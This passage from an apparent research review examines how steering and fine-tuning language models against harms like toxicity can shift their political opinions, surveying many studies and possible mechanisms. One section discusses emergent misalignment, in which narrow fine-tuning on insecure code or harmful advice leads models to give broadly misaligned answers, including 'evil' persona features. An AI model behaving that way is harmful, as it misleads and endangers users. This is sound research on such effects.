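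Conditional steering against toxicity should have no effect on a request for a recipe, but a heated question about immigration may resemble toxic prompts closely enough to switch the steering on. The political questions most likely to trigger it would then be the ones where a change in stance matters most. Nobody has published a test of this.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Running every test after every intervention is slow, so Ong and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict the side effects in advance. They first had to measure many of them. They steered each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at five strengths, and generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at every strength. Another language model scored each response for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

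For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. If a behaviour's score rises from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength goes from −2 to 2, the slope is 0.1. They averaged the slopes over the prompts to get, for each pair of behaviours, one number for how much steering the first affects the second.

A typical intervention had 22 to 33 side effects, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Testing several strengths gives better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because a side effect that grows steadily with strength is unlikely to be due to chance variation in a few responses.

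About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which responses became either longer and more elaborate or more terse. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern involves more than word count. It could still complicate a political audit, because terse answers have less room for qualifications and may look more partisan even when the model's position hasn't changed.

When steering each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The same could be true of toxicity and politics, so finding that steering a model to the political right makes its language more toxic would not establish that steering against toxicity moves it to the left.

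This also explains why the similarity of two steering directions is a poor guide to side effects. *A* is exactly as similar to *B* as *B* is to *A*, so similarity can't predict two effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues instead estimate how steering at one layer will change later layers. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learn a map from activations at the steered layer to activations four or five layers later. They also train a probe for each behaviour, a simple formula that detects the behaviour from the later activations. They apply the map to a steering direction to get the expected change at the later layer, then use the probe to predict whether that change would strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

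For the major side effects that the method flagged, the predicted direction was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The size of an effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, and much less on which one the researchers had steered. The results of Siu and colleagues suggest that moral and political answers are among the behaviours that are easy to disturb, since these and social behaviours were the most affected whichever target they steered.

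The forecasting study doesn't test that suggestion, because none of its six sets of prompts is about politics. Its code-repair prompts, for example, are unlikely to elicit a model's views on abortion.

The method could be extended to politics, because it needs only a steering direction for the intervention and a probe for the behaviour at risk. A developer could train a probe on left-leaning and right-leaning answers from the unsteered model, then compare it with a toxicity direction before steering with that direction. Because the calculation uses each model's own activations, it could in principle predict a leftward shift in one model and a rightward shift in another. But between a fifth and a third of the method's forecasts are wrong, so it is better suited to deciding which political subjects to test first than to replacing the tests.

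## Does training for one narrow goal shift a model's values?

Fine-tuning a model on a few dozen examples about one subject can shift its answers on unrelated political questions. The evidence is stronger than it is for steering, because researchers have tested a much larger model and measured the result in several ways. It is weaker for safety training in particular, because most of these experiments used other narrow data, such as business advice, or studied safety training only in combination with the other training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

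### Rewarding true statements

The first clear case involved truthfulness. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during fine-tuning, to score true statements higher than false ones. They used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each dataset.

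They then used these reward models to score the 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements in TwinViews-13k, which Siu and colleagues later used in their steering tests. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. Left-leaning statements had their largest advantage on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxation.

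Political content in the training data could explain the reward models' lean, so Fulay and colleagues searched for it with keywords, read the matches and removed the political examples before training. These made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Style could also explain the lean if words like "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, because a reward model could then learn to give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler program that uses only runs of up to three words. It leaned the same way as the reward models on the machine-written facts but showed no clear relationship to them on the other three datasets, so style probably isn't the main cause.

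The lean might have two other explanations. Many TwinViews statements are partly claims of fact, such as the claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and a reward model trained on truth might score them on their accuracy rather than their politics. The lean might also come from pretraining. Pretrained models generate text rather than scores, so Fulay and colleagues had no earlier score to compare with and could not measure how much the training changed the lean. A later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), attributes value biases in reward models to the pretrained models they are built on. Training the same Pythia models to prefer the *false* statements would be a useful control. If those models also leaned left, training on truth could not be the cause.

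A reward model's bias also may not carry over to the chatbot it helps to train. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined Starling, a chatbot whose reward model is public. They gave the reward model 554 opinion questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. On average it rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States, and its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans rated the same countries in Gallup polls. The chatbot's own ranking had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to that of the pretrained model. Ryan and colleagues think the reward model had no chance to influence the chatbot's answers because such questions did not come up during Starling's training.

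### Fifty examples of workplace advice

When developers fine-tune a model directly on written answers, the effects can spread much further. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. For their main comparison, they wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. For a question about the best tax base, for example, they stressed the economic cost of taxing capital in the right-leaning answer and how much capital the rich own in the left-leaning one.

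They also made sets that a company might use. One contained business and finance advice, in left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Another contained 50 answers to workplace questions about hiring, performance reviews and office conflicts.

The researchers then asked each model about ten subjects absent from the training data, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. The original GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. The table gives the change in the average score, so a positive number is a move to the left. The GPT-4.1 figure for balanced economics is an average of the paper's results for the ten subjects.

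| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Shift in GPT-4.1 | Shift in Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 | – |
| Balanced economics | 200 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 | – |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 | −0.04 |

In GPT-4.1, training on the workplace advice caused a shift about 90% as large as training on left-leaning economics did, with a quarter as many examples. Gemma shifted in the same directions, but less than GPT-4.1 in every case except balanced economics.

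It is debatable how innocuous the workplace advice was. One answer warns against making everyone return to the office, because this burdens caregivers and disabled employees most. Another says that using a colleague's they/them pronouns is a matter of basic respect, whatever older team members think of the grammar. The answers are polite and a moderation filter would not block them, but most American readers would recognise them as left-leaning. Graham and colleagues label the set as focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, and they did not test workplace advice with a different slant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an incidental slant spreads to other subjects, but it gives no reason to think that workplace advice in general moves a model to the left.

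That still matters for safety training. A developer who wants fewer insults might fine-tune a chatbot on a few hundred example replies to angry users. If the people or programs that write those replies share a political outlook, the replies could have a similar slant.

An average shift can also hide very different kinds of change. When the researchers asked open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model and the one trained on workplace advice never did. All three scored within a percentage point of each other on a standard school mathematics test.

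### Why balanced data moved the model

Training GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers moved it to the right on all ten subjects. The effect was largest on criminal justice (−0.11) and the environment (−0.10). Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced writing about economics has right-leaning implications compared with the model's starting point.

Another possibility is that the model became more neutral. If it started out somewhat left of the middle, a more even-handed reply would also score as a move to the right. Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. The researchers compared GPT-4.1's answers to 1,506 Pew opinion survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. After balanced training, the model's answers moved closer to those of both parties, though the shift toward Republicans was larger.

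The results for Gemma don't fit as well. When forced to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the unmodified model chose the left-leaning one 39% of the time. After balanced economics training this fell to 32%, which looks like a real move to the right, since a more neutral model should have moved towards 50%. In GPT-4.1, the shift shrank to between zero and −0.04, depending on the subject, when the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in the friendly style of a chatbot, so some of the original effect may come from sounding like an economist.

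A developer can't assume, then, that training on politically balanced data will leave a model's political values unchanged, because any shift depends on where the model started as well as on the examples.

### How solid the result is

Graham and colleagues included a negative control of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. If the effect is political, the political scores on these questions should not change. They barely moved, which suggests that the judge's scores do not simply reflect any change in the model's writing.

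The hobby questions worked less well as a control in a companion experiment, where the researchers fine-tuned the model on accurate food-safety answers and scored its replies on a scale from scientific to credulous. Scores on the hobby questions moved by 0.27, more than on 14 of the 15 other subjects, so a control question can evidently be neutral on one scale but not on another.

The political result doesn't depend on the judge. When forced to choose between two options, the model trained on left-leaning economics chose the left-leaning one 84% of the time, and the model trained on right-leaning economics chose it 23% of the time. On the Pew questions, the researchers scored each model's similarity to each party from 0 to 1 and subtracted the Republican score from the Democratic one. The difference was 0.047 for the original GPT-4.1, 0.072 after left-leaning training and 0.008 after right-leaning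 training. Both shifts are in the expected direction but small. The difference grew after left-leaning training because the model's similarity to Republicans fell from 0.662 to 0.628, while its similarity to Democrats fell only slightly, from 0.709 to 0.701.

Other narrow data has produced less predictable results. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B to favour coastal sports teams and another to favour southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. On nine political questions chosen in advance, the two versions mostly gave similar answers, with no clear lean either way, though both differed from the original model and occasionally gave radical answers. Graham and colleagues did see the shifts they expected when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on musical tastes.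 A taste for country music moved it right, and a taste for hip-hop and pop moved it left. Their music answers sometimes contained opinions as well as tastes, such as a complaint about filthy lyrics, which may explain the different result. An audit that tests only for the expected shift could miss other changes in a model's values.

### Previewing the shift and diluting it

Graham and colleagues propose predicting such shifts before training by using few-shot prompting, which takes little compute. They put five of the training examples into the unmodified model's prompt, told it to continue with the same style and perspective on all topics, and asked it the test questions. If the model can recognise a slant in the examples, its answers should shift in the same direction as they would after fine-tuning.

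The preview worked for left-leaning economics, showing about 70% of the shift that fine-tuning later produced, averaged over the ten subjects. For right-leaning economics it showed only about 5%, and on criminal justice it showed a shift in the wrong direction (+0.07, where fine-tuning gave −0.28). The preview also gave little warning in a test with insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave broadly after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this partly to safety training, which fine-tuning can override but a prompt cannot. A clear shift in the preview is therefore a good reason to recheck the data, but testing after fine-tuning is still necessary when the preview shows no shift.

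Graham and colleagues tried to reduce the shift by mixing in one generic example, on topics such as programming and productivity, for each economics example. After left-leaning training, about half of the shift remained, and it was still statistically significant on all ten subjects. After right-leaning training, only about a tenth remained, with significant shifts on two subjects. They suggest that generic data weakens a rightward shift more because GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with.

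Adding opposing opinions may work better than adding neutral filler. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three pretrained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. To score a model they counted its answers that matched each group's majority:

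*agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)*

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with both groups equally often. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the mixture of answers in the training data. If 70% of the examples were Democratic answers, for instance, the agreement score with Democrats typically ended up above 0.7. The models also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions the training had not covered. When they reasoned before answering, they followed the mixture more closely.

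Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the lean in Llama-3.1-8B. Further training on written answers brought the model back to 0.5 whatever its starting point, as long as the new mixture was roughly even. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, mostly left the lean in place when given the same balanced data. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to remove a strong lean.

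Liu and colleagues also trained small models on larger models' responses to ordinary tasks that didn't explicitly ask for opinions, and the small models picked up the larger models' political leanings. Developers often use a stronger model to write their fine-tuning examples, as Graham and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that such examples may pass on the stronger model's political leanings even if a search finds no political content in them.

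### Training for honesty or empathy

Developers often train for a general quality such as honesty. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such qualities, which it calls values: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalisation, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humour, justice, discretion, deception and violence. It included the last two to show what happens when training works against safety.

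The researchers took their data from four existing collections of paired responses. A language model labelled the values expressed in each response, and the researchers kept the pairs in which only one response expressed the value they wanted. They marked that response as preferred and trained eight open models with DPO, one version for each value. The training sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to about 66,500 for empathy.

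Training a model for one value also changed other qualities. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency. Training for any of the values made models more validating and more inclined to express empathy. The researchers consider this a risk because it can encourage flattery and emotional attachment. On 500 harmful requests, models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than before. Models trained for deception or violence refused less often, and those trained for creativity refused even less often. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

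It is hard to say how much of this came from training, because Arora and colleagues tested for side effects with the training combined with an instruction in the prompt to express the value. In the chat models, the instruction caused most of the increase in how often they expressed it. The chat version of Mistral Nemo expressed the target value in 2.8% of replies at first, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both. A company that only fine-tunes its chatbot might see much smaller side effects.

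Arora and colleagues tested which values models expressed, using 6,360 prompts on 212 political issues, including environmental sustainability and cryptocurrency regulation. They did not measure political stance, but labelling each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral would show whether training for honesty or fairness changed the models' positions. This would test something closer to a real safety intervention than the economics experiments did.

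### What post-training does as a whole

Post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining, seems to move models a long way to the left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and chat versions of three models. It used policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and placed the models on a scale computed from the voters' answers. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats average about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.

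| Model | Move to the left, 2022 questions | Move to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The pretrained versions were mostly near the centre, and the chat versions ended up close to the average strong Democrat. Llama moved least on the 2022 questions because its pretrained version was already at −1.73.

These numbers cannot tell a developer what the safety part of post-training did. Between the pretrained and the chat version, the developers taught the model to follow instructions, adopt a helpful tone, give answers that people rate highly and refuse dangerous requests. Any of these could have moved the answers, and one could have cancelled part of another. Isolating the safety part requires two models with the same pretraining and the same post-training, except that one version leaves out the safety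 examples:

*safety shift = S(full training) − S(training without safety examples)*

Companies could run this comparison on their own models, but outsiders usually get only the finished chat model and sometimes the pretrained one. Any difference the comparison showed would still depend on the rest of the training, since safety examples might have a different effect on a model that had learned its tone from other data.

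A pretrained model's political leaning is also hard to measure. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) found that pretrained models scored near the centre on political quizzes but leaned mildly left in three tests of the text they wrote. Rozado suggests that they often answer quizzes incoherently, and a model that answers at random will look like a centrist. Aldahoul and colleagues checked for one form of this by reversing the order of the options. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its pretrained version always chose whichever option came first. The other three usually gave the same answer in both orders. But a model that said "support" to every proposal would also pass that check, and it would land near the centre if the survey contained similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals. If the pretrained models did this, part of their apparent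 move to the left would come from learning to answer the question.

Many studies find that chat models lean left. Experiments with different training data suggest that this lean depends more on developers' choices than on alignment itself, although *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) presents it as an unavoidable result of alignment. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two general-purpose datasets, one made it more neutral on immigration, while the other, Alpaca, a machine-written set of everyday tasks, raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. Much of the shift came early. On the first dataset, neutral responses were close to their peak after 9% of the training.

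Bhatia and colleagues found that the later stage of training, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, usually changed models' stances little. They attribute this to popular datasets, in which the two responses in a pair tend to take the same position, so preferring one over the other teaches the model nothing about politics. But their results include exceptions. Training with one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a response supporting action on climate change by 0.27, compared with 0.01 for DPO on the same data. A safety dataset could have a bigger effect if its preferred responses were consistently more cautious or more progressive than the rejected ones, and developers can check for this before training.

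### Whose opinions a chatbot moves towards

Post-training can also shift a model's cultural stance. Ryan and colleagues compared the answers of nine open models, at different stages of training, with those of survey respondents in seven countries, using 245 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. They measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched each country's, then compared the match for the United States with those for the other countries.

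The pretrained Llama 2 7B matched Americans better than Jordanians by 0.3% and better than Chinese people by 1.4%. In the chat version, these gaps grew to 4.5% and 3.1%. The pretrained model matched Nigerians better than Americans by 2.5%, but the chat version matched Americans better by 3.5%. The match with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States. The other models showed similar trends, although different developers had trained them with different data and methods.

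Few developers would have chosen this result. Post-training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers had concentrated on English. A model can thus get better at understanding Arabic while its agreement with Jordanians' opinions falls relative to its agreement with Americans'.

The measure compares whole distributions, so a model that puts 95% of its probability on one answer will match a divided country badly even if it picks that country's most popular answer. If post-training makes a model more confident, its match with divided countries will fall more than its match with countries where most people agree. Part of the move away from Jordan, China or Nigeria could in principle come from this, with no change in which answers the model favours. Reporting the most probable answer alongside the full distribution would help distinguish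 greater confidence from a change in favoured answers. Liu and colleagues reported both in their study of American groups and found the exaggerated leanings on both measures.

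## Why would a narrow intervention move unrelated opinions?

There are at least five plausible reasons why steering or training a model against one specific harm could shift its unrelated opinions, and no experiment has yet shown which of them apply. More than one could contribute to the same shift. Telling them apart matters because the remedies differ. For example, a developer can rebalance training examples that happen to lean one way, but can't remove a shift that follows from the safety goal without changing the goal.

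### Political content in the examples

The simplest explanation is that the examples or their labels reflect politics as well as the harm, as in the earlier case of toxic posts about immigration. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a general form of this problem in steering, where a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up factors that occur alongside the concept, even if the model represents the concept itself cleanly.

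The format of a text can also be one of these factors. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, used a direction in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. She then gave the model 84 unfinished sentences and measured its activations along that direction. On 83 of them, the largest contributor to the "Republican" score was a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal investigative language. Republicans had written most of the tweets in that format, so a chatbot's tendency to answer in lists registered as a slight lean to the right, even though its text was neutral. A toxicity direction could acquire a political component by accident in the same way.

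If a shift remained after developers balanced the examples politically, that would be evidence against this explanation. Some results already suggest it is incomplete. In experiments by Siu and colleagues, the same hallucination examples moved two models in opposite directions. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on true statements leaned left even with the political examples removed.

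### An inferred speaker

A pretrained model learns which traits tend to go together by learning to continue text from many kinds of writers. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) notes that everyday choices, such as brewed tea or a latte, often correlate with politics, and finds that language models encode such correlations. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers might therefore teach a model what sort of person would write them, and the model would then answer other questions as that person would. This would explain why the workplace advice that Graham and colleagues used moved GPT-4.1 to the left, if the advice resembles the work of a progressive consultant, who would probably also have progressive views on prisons.

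The best evidence for such personas comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) traced this behavior in GPT-4o to a "toxic persona" feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) looked for similar features in four open models. For each model, it compared a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. The versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to general questions 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the field, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

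The researchers then compared the two versions' internal features and picked about 30 candidates per model, including features related to manipulation, sarcasm and evading restrictions. They added each feature to a well-behaved model while it ran, and about a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on prompts asking for an "evil" assistant, and adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Some of the personas also had opinions, and one feature in Gemma 2 produced moral rules about gender. Conversely, *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by restraining a fixed set of features during fine-tuning.

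However, the content of the training text was not enough to cause the effect. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did change them. Developers who fine-tune on model-written replies may therefore run a greater risk than those who use ordinary web text.

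The same explanation could apply to steering. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that quotations from morally questionable characters activated the toxic persona feature most strongly, and it interprets the feature as a simulated character rather than a single trait. If a toxicity direction contains such a character, subtracting it could remove the character's opinions along with the insults.

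Evidence for political personas is weaker. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven models a total of 200,000 invented persona descriptions and found that these shifted their Political Compass results, more so in larger models. But those models received the persona in the prompt, and an intervention against toxicity doesn't include a persona description. Graham and colleagues read their models' outputs and concluded that personas explain part of what they saw. The model they trained on a snobbish taste for classical music, for example, sounded like a professor who was right-leaning about transgender people and left-leaning about the environment.

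Another of their results is hard to explain with a persona. After training on right-leaning answers, models were more likely to choose right over left at a fork in the road, and clockwise over anticlockwise when stirring. Conservatives have no such preference, so this looks more like an association between words. The researchers suspect the association is shallow, because the models showed no preference between east and west.

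If a model has adopted a persona, its opinions should move in the combinations found among real people, but in Terry's sports-team experiment they did not. The coastal and southern versions both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. The southern version occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 and, when asked why, sometimes replied that it had meant 9. That looks like a loss of coherence, but the training data consisted only of team names given in answer to one question, which may be too little to suggest any particular speaker.

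### Shared features inside the model

A layer whose activations are a list of 4,000 numbers has only 4,000 fully independent directions, but it has room for vastly more that are *almost* independent. Many researchers believe that models use this room to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. Suppose *v* is a direction for toxicity and *w* a direction for some political view, both scaled to length one. Adding *αv* to the activations changes the amount of *w* by

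*α (v·w) = α cos θ*

where *θ* is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.1, pushing the model 10 units along *v* also moves it one unit along *w*.

Siu and colleagues consider superposition the simplest explanation of the side effects they measured, but not an established one, because the evidence for it comes mainly from very small artificial networks. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. They derive mathematically that strengthening one feature through training also strengthens its neighbours, in proportion to their similarity to it.

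The overlap may also reflect meaning. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared Americans' survey ratings of 301 words, on scales such as kind–cruel, with the positions of those words inside language models. Scales that were correlated in people's ratings also tended to have similar directions in the models. When the researchers pushed a word along one scale, the model's judgement of it changed on related scales too. For example, making "winter" more beautiful also made it more kind. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned scales shifted by about 10 percentage points. Forcing the directions apart reduced these effects but made the model's representation of words match human ratings about 20% less well. A developer who separated politeness from tolerance in this way might damage the model's representation of both. The study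 couldn't test politics directly because people's ratings on the liberal–conservative scale varied too much to use.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that connect one political topic with another. They fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For every neuron (here, a single number computed within a layer), they measured how differently it behaved in the two versions:

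*S = √[ average of (a_right − a_left)² ]*

where *a* is the neuron's activation and the average runs over all the words of the responses. They kept roughly the top 5% of neurons for each topic. Most of these were the same for all six topics, and the researchers call them general political neurons.

To test what the neurons do, Zhang and colleagues copied activations from a right-leaning version into the original model as it wrote. Copying the general neurons moved the model's answers to the right on all the topics, while copying the neurons specific to one topic mainly moved answers on that topic. They then fine-tuned the models again with the general neurons frozen. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced their score for spread to other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, averaged over the six training topics, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce it. They report a reduction of about 20%, which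 appears to be the fall in points, since the relative reduction is about a third. The benefit varied widely by training topic, with spread falling by half for crime but by only 8% for science.

So the general neurons carry part of the connection between topics, but most of the spread remained without them. Some may not be specifically political, because the overlap between topics is so large that they could be the neurons that change most under any fine-tuning. Training two versions of the model on a non-political contrast, such as formal and chatty writing, would show whether the same neurons change. The experiment also used openly political training data, so it shows how views on crime can affect views on race, but not that an intervention against insults would affect either.

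The layer at which a developer intervenes may also matter. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computed separate directions for several political ideas in Llama3-8B. At the eighth layer, the direction for economic equality, a left-leaning idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-leaning one. By the 28th layer, the correlation was −0.17. Steering toward one idea at the eighth layer could therefore also move the model toward the other, even though the two are separate in later layers. These figures come from the least accurate of the three methods tested, so the early overlap may partly reflect the method.

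The main evidence against simple overlap comes from Ong and colleagues, who found that the similarity of two directions predicts side effects poorly. Developers often use similarity to the refusal direction as a safety check, but it had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. This need not contradict the word study. Kozlowski and colleagues changed single words at the model's input, while Ong and colleagues steered the middle layers, and later layers can transform a change before it reaches the output. The side effects still shared a structure, equivalent to about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the data. Accidental overlaps would probably be more scattered.

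A more direct test would be to remove the political component from a toxicity direction and steer again. If political answers moved just as much, overlap between the toxicity and political directions could not be the cause. Ong and colleagues cite a similar experiment on personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in which making the directions independent did not eliminate the interference.

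### Taking positions at all

An intervention might change how readily a model expresses its political leanings without changing the leanings themselves. Tam argues that post-training did this to Llama 3.1 8B. She compared the pretrained and chat versions on 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters. The pretrained version often took a side, sometimes left and sometimes right. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The chat version called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments for and against, and it described Medicare for All without judging it.

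The activations changed in a similar way. The pretrained version's scores along the direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the chat version's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam also identified five features that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Across the 84 prompts, these were sometimes active in the pretrained version but never in the chat version. When she artificially added the anti-Biden feature, the pretrained version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat version still gave a balanced description.

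Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without deleting it. The chat version still distinguishes the parties, since its activations can be used to tell which of two tweets, one from each party, is Republican about 94% of the time. In her earlier work, amplifying the whole partisan direction, instead of one feature, made the chat version reverse its stance on some issues. It is less certain that the structure is the same as before post-training, because she found the direction in the chat version and did not fit a separate one to the pretrained version. She also studied only one model and picked out the political features by reading tweets herself.

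Hu and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral-7B. They steered the model politically to the right, asked it about taxing the rich, and looked at the top-ranked next word at each layer. "Negative" ranked first until the last two layers, where the beginning of "subjective" replaced it, as in a reply that the question is subjective.

If a model's neutrality works like this, an intervention against toxicity could strengthen it, so that the model stops taking sides, or weaken it, so that existing leanings show. Weakened neutrality might explain Terry's results. The original model usually denied having personal beliefs, and the training used only opinionated answers, so Terry suggests that the model may simply have learned to express opinions.

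A single hidden leaning would fail as an explanation if a model gave clear answers to the same questions before and after the intervention but switched sides. It already fails for the economics experiments of Graham and colleagues, who moved the same GPT-4.1 model to the left with one set of answers and to the right with another.

### Values in the safety goal

The shift may also follow from what the developers were trying to do. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. His argument has five premises:

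1. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and these aims involve moral judgements.
2. In practice, avoiding harm means preventing hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which reflects progressive commitments to inclusion and non-discrimination.
3. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which conflicts more often with positions on the right, such as denial of climate change.
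4. Developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives tend to emphasise more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
5. Post-training introduces the left-leaning bias, and models do not simply absorb it from internet text.

Hagendorff admits that many studies of political bias in language models use poor methods, but he thinks the left-wing lean they report must be real because so many of them agree. He also cites research associating left-wing governments with lower inequality and better public health, and concludes that left-leaning values fit the aim of avoiding harm.

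Researchers disagree about where the lean comes from. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes it to the large amount of progressive Western material in the training data. Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and chat models supports Hagendorff, but Rozado's results for text written by pretrained models do not, so both pretraining and later training may contribute.

Avoiding harm favors left-leaning opinions only under a particular view of which harms count. People on the right care about harm too, as scores on the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* suggest, but they often disagree with the left about who is being harmed. Opponents of abortion, for instance, see it as a serious harm to the unborn. Honesty can't settle every political question either, because evidence can show that the climate is warming but can't determine how high taxes should be. Fulay and colleagues' reward models,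 though trained to favor true statements, scored right-leaning statements about taxation higher than left-leaning ones.

Hagendorff's argument about what the guidelines omit is stronger, but developers could change those guidelines. A company could instruct its model to respect tradition as well as to avoid insults. His premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that models trained under guidelines like today's will tend to lean left.

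Experiments on narrow interventions do not show a consistent move to the left. Steering against hallucination, which is meant to make a model more truthful, moved Llama to the right. The detoxifying text that Lu and colleagues generated was more right-leaning than ordinary GPT-2 text. Hagendorff's claim, however, concerns models that have actually become harmless and honest. Steering may be a poor test of that claim because it often failed to reduce hallucination. The detoxifying text did make models less toxic, so those models' political answers would be a better test.

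### Is a foreseeable shift a fault?

Hagendorff's argument is still useful for narrow interventions, because it suggests that developers could foresee some of the shifts. Suppose a model sometimes agrees that immigrants are criminals by nature, and its developers train it to reject hateful claims about groups. If a political questionnaire contains a similar statement, the model's score will move to the left, which the developers should expect because they aimed to make it reject such statements. That aim doesn't imply a change in the model's answers about corporation tax. If those answers change too, one of the other explanations is more likely.

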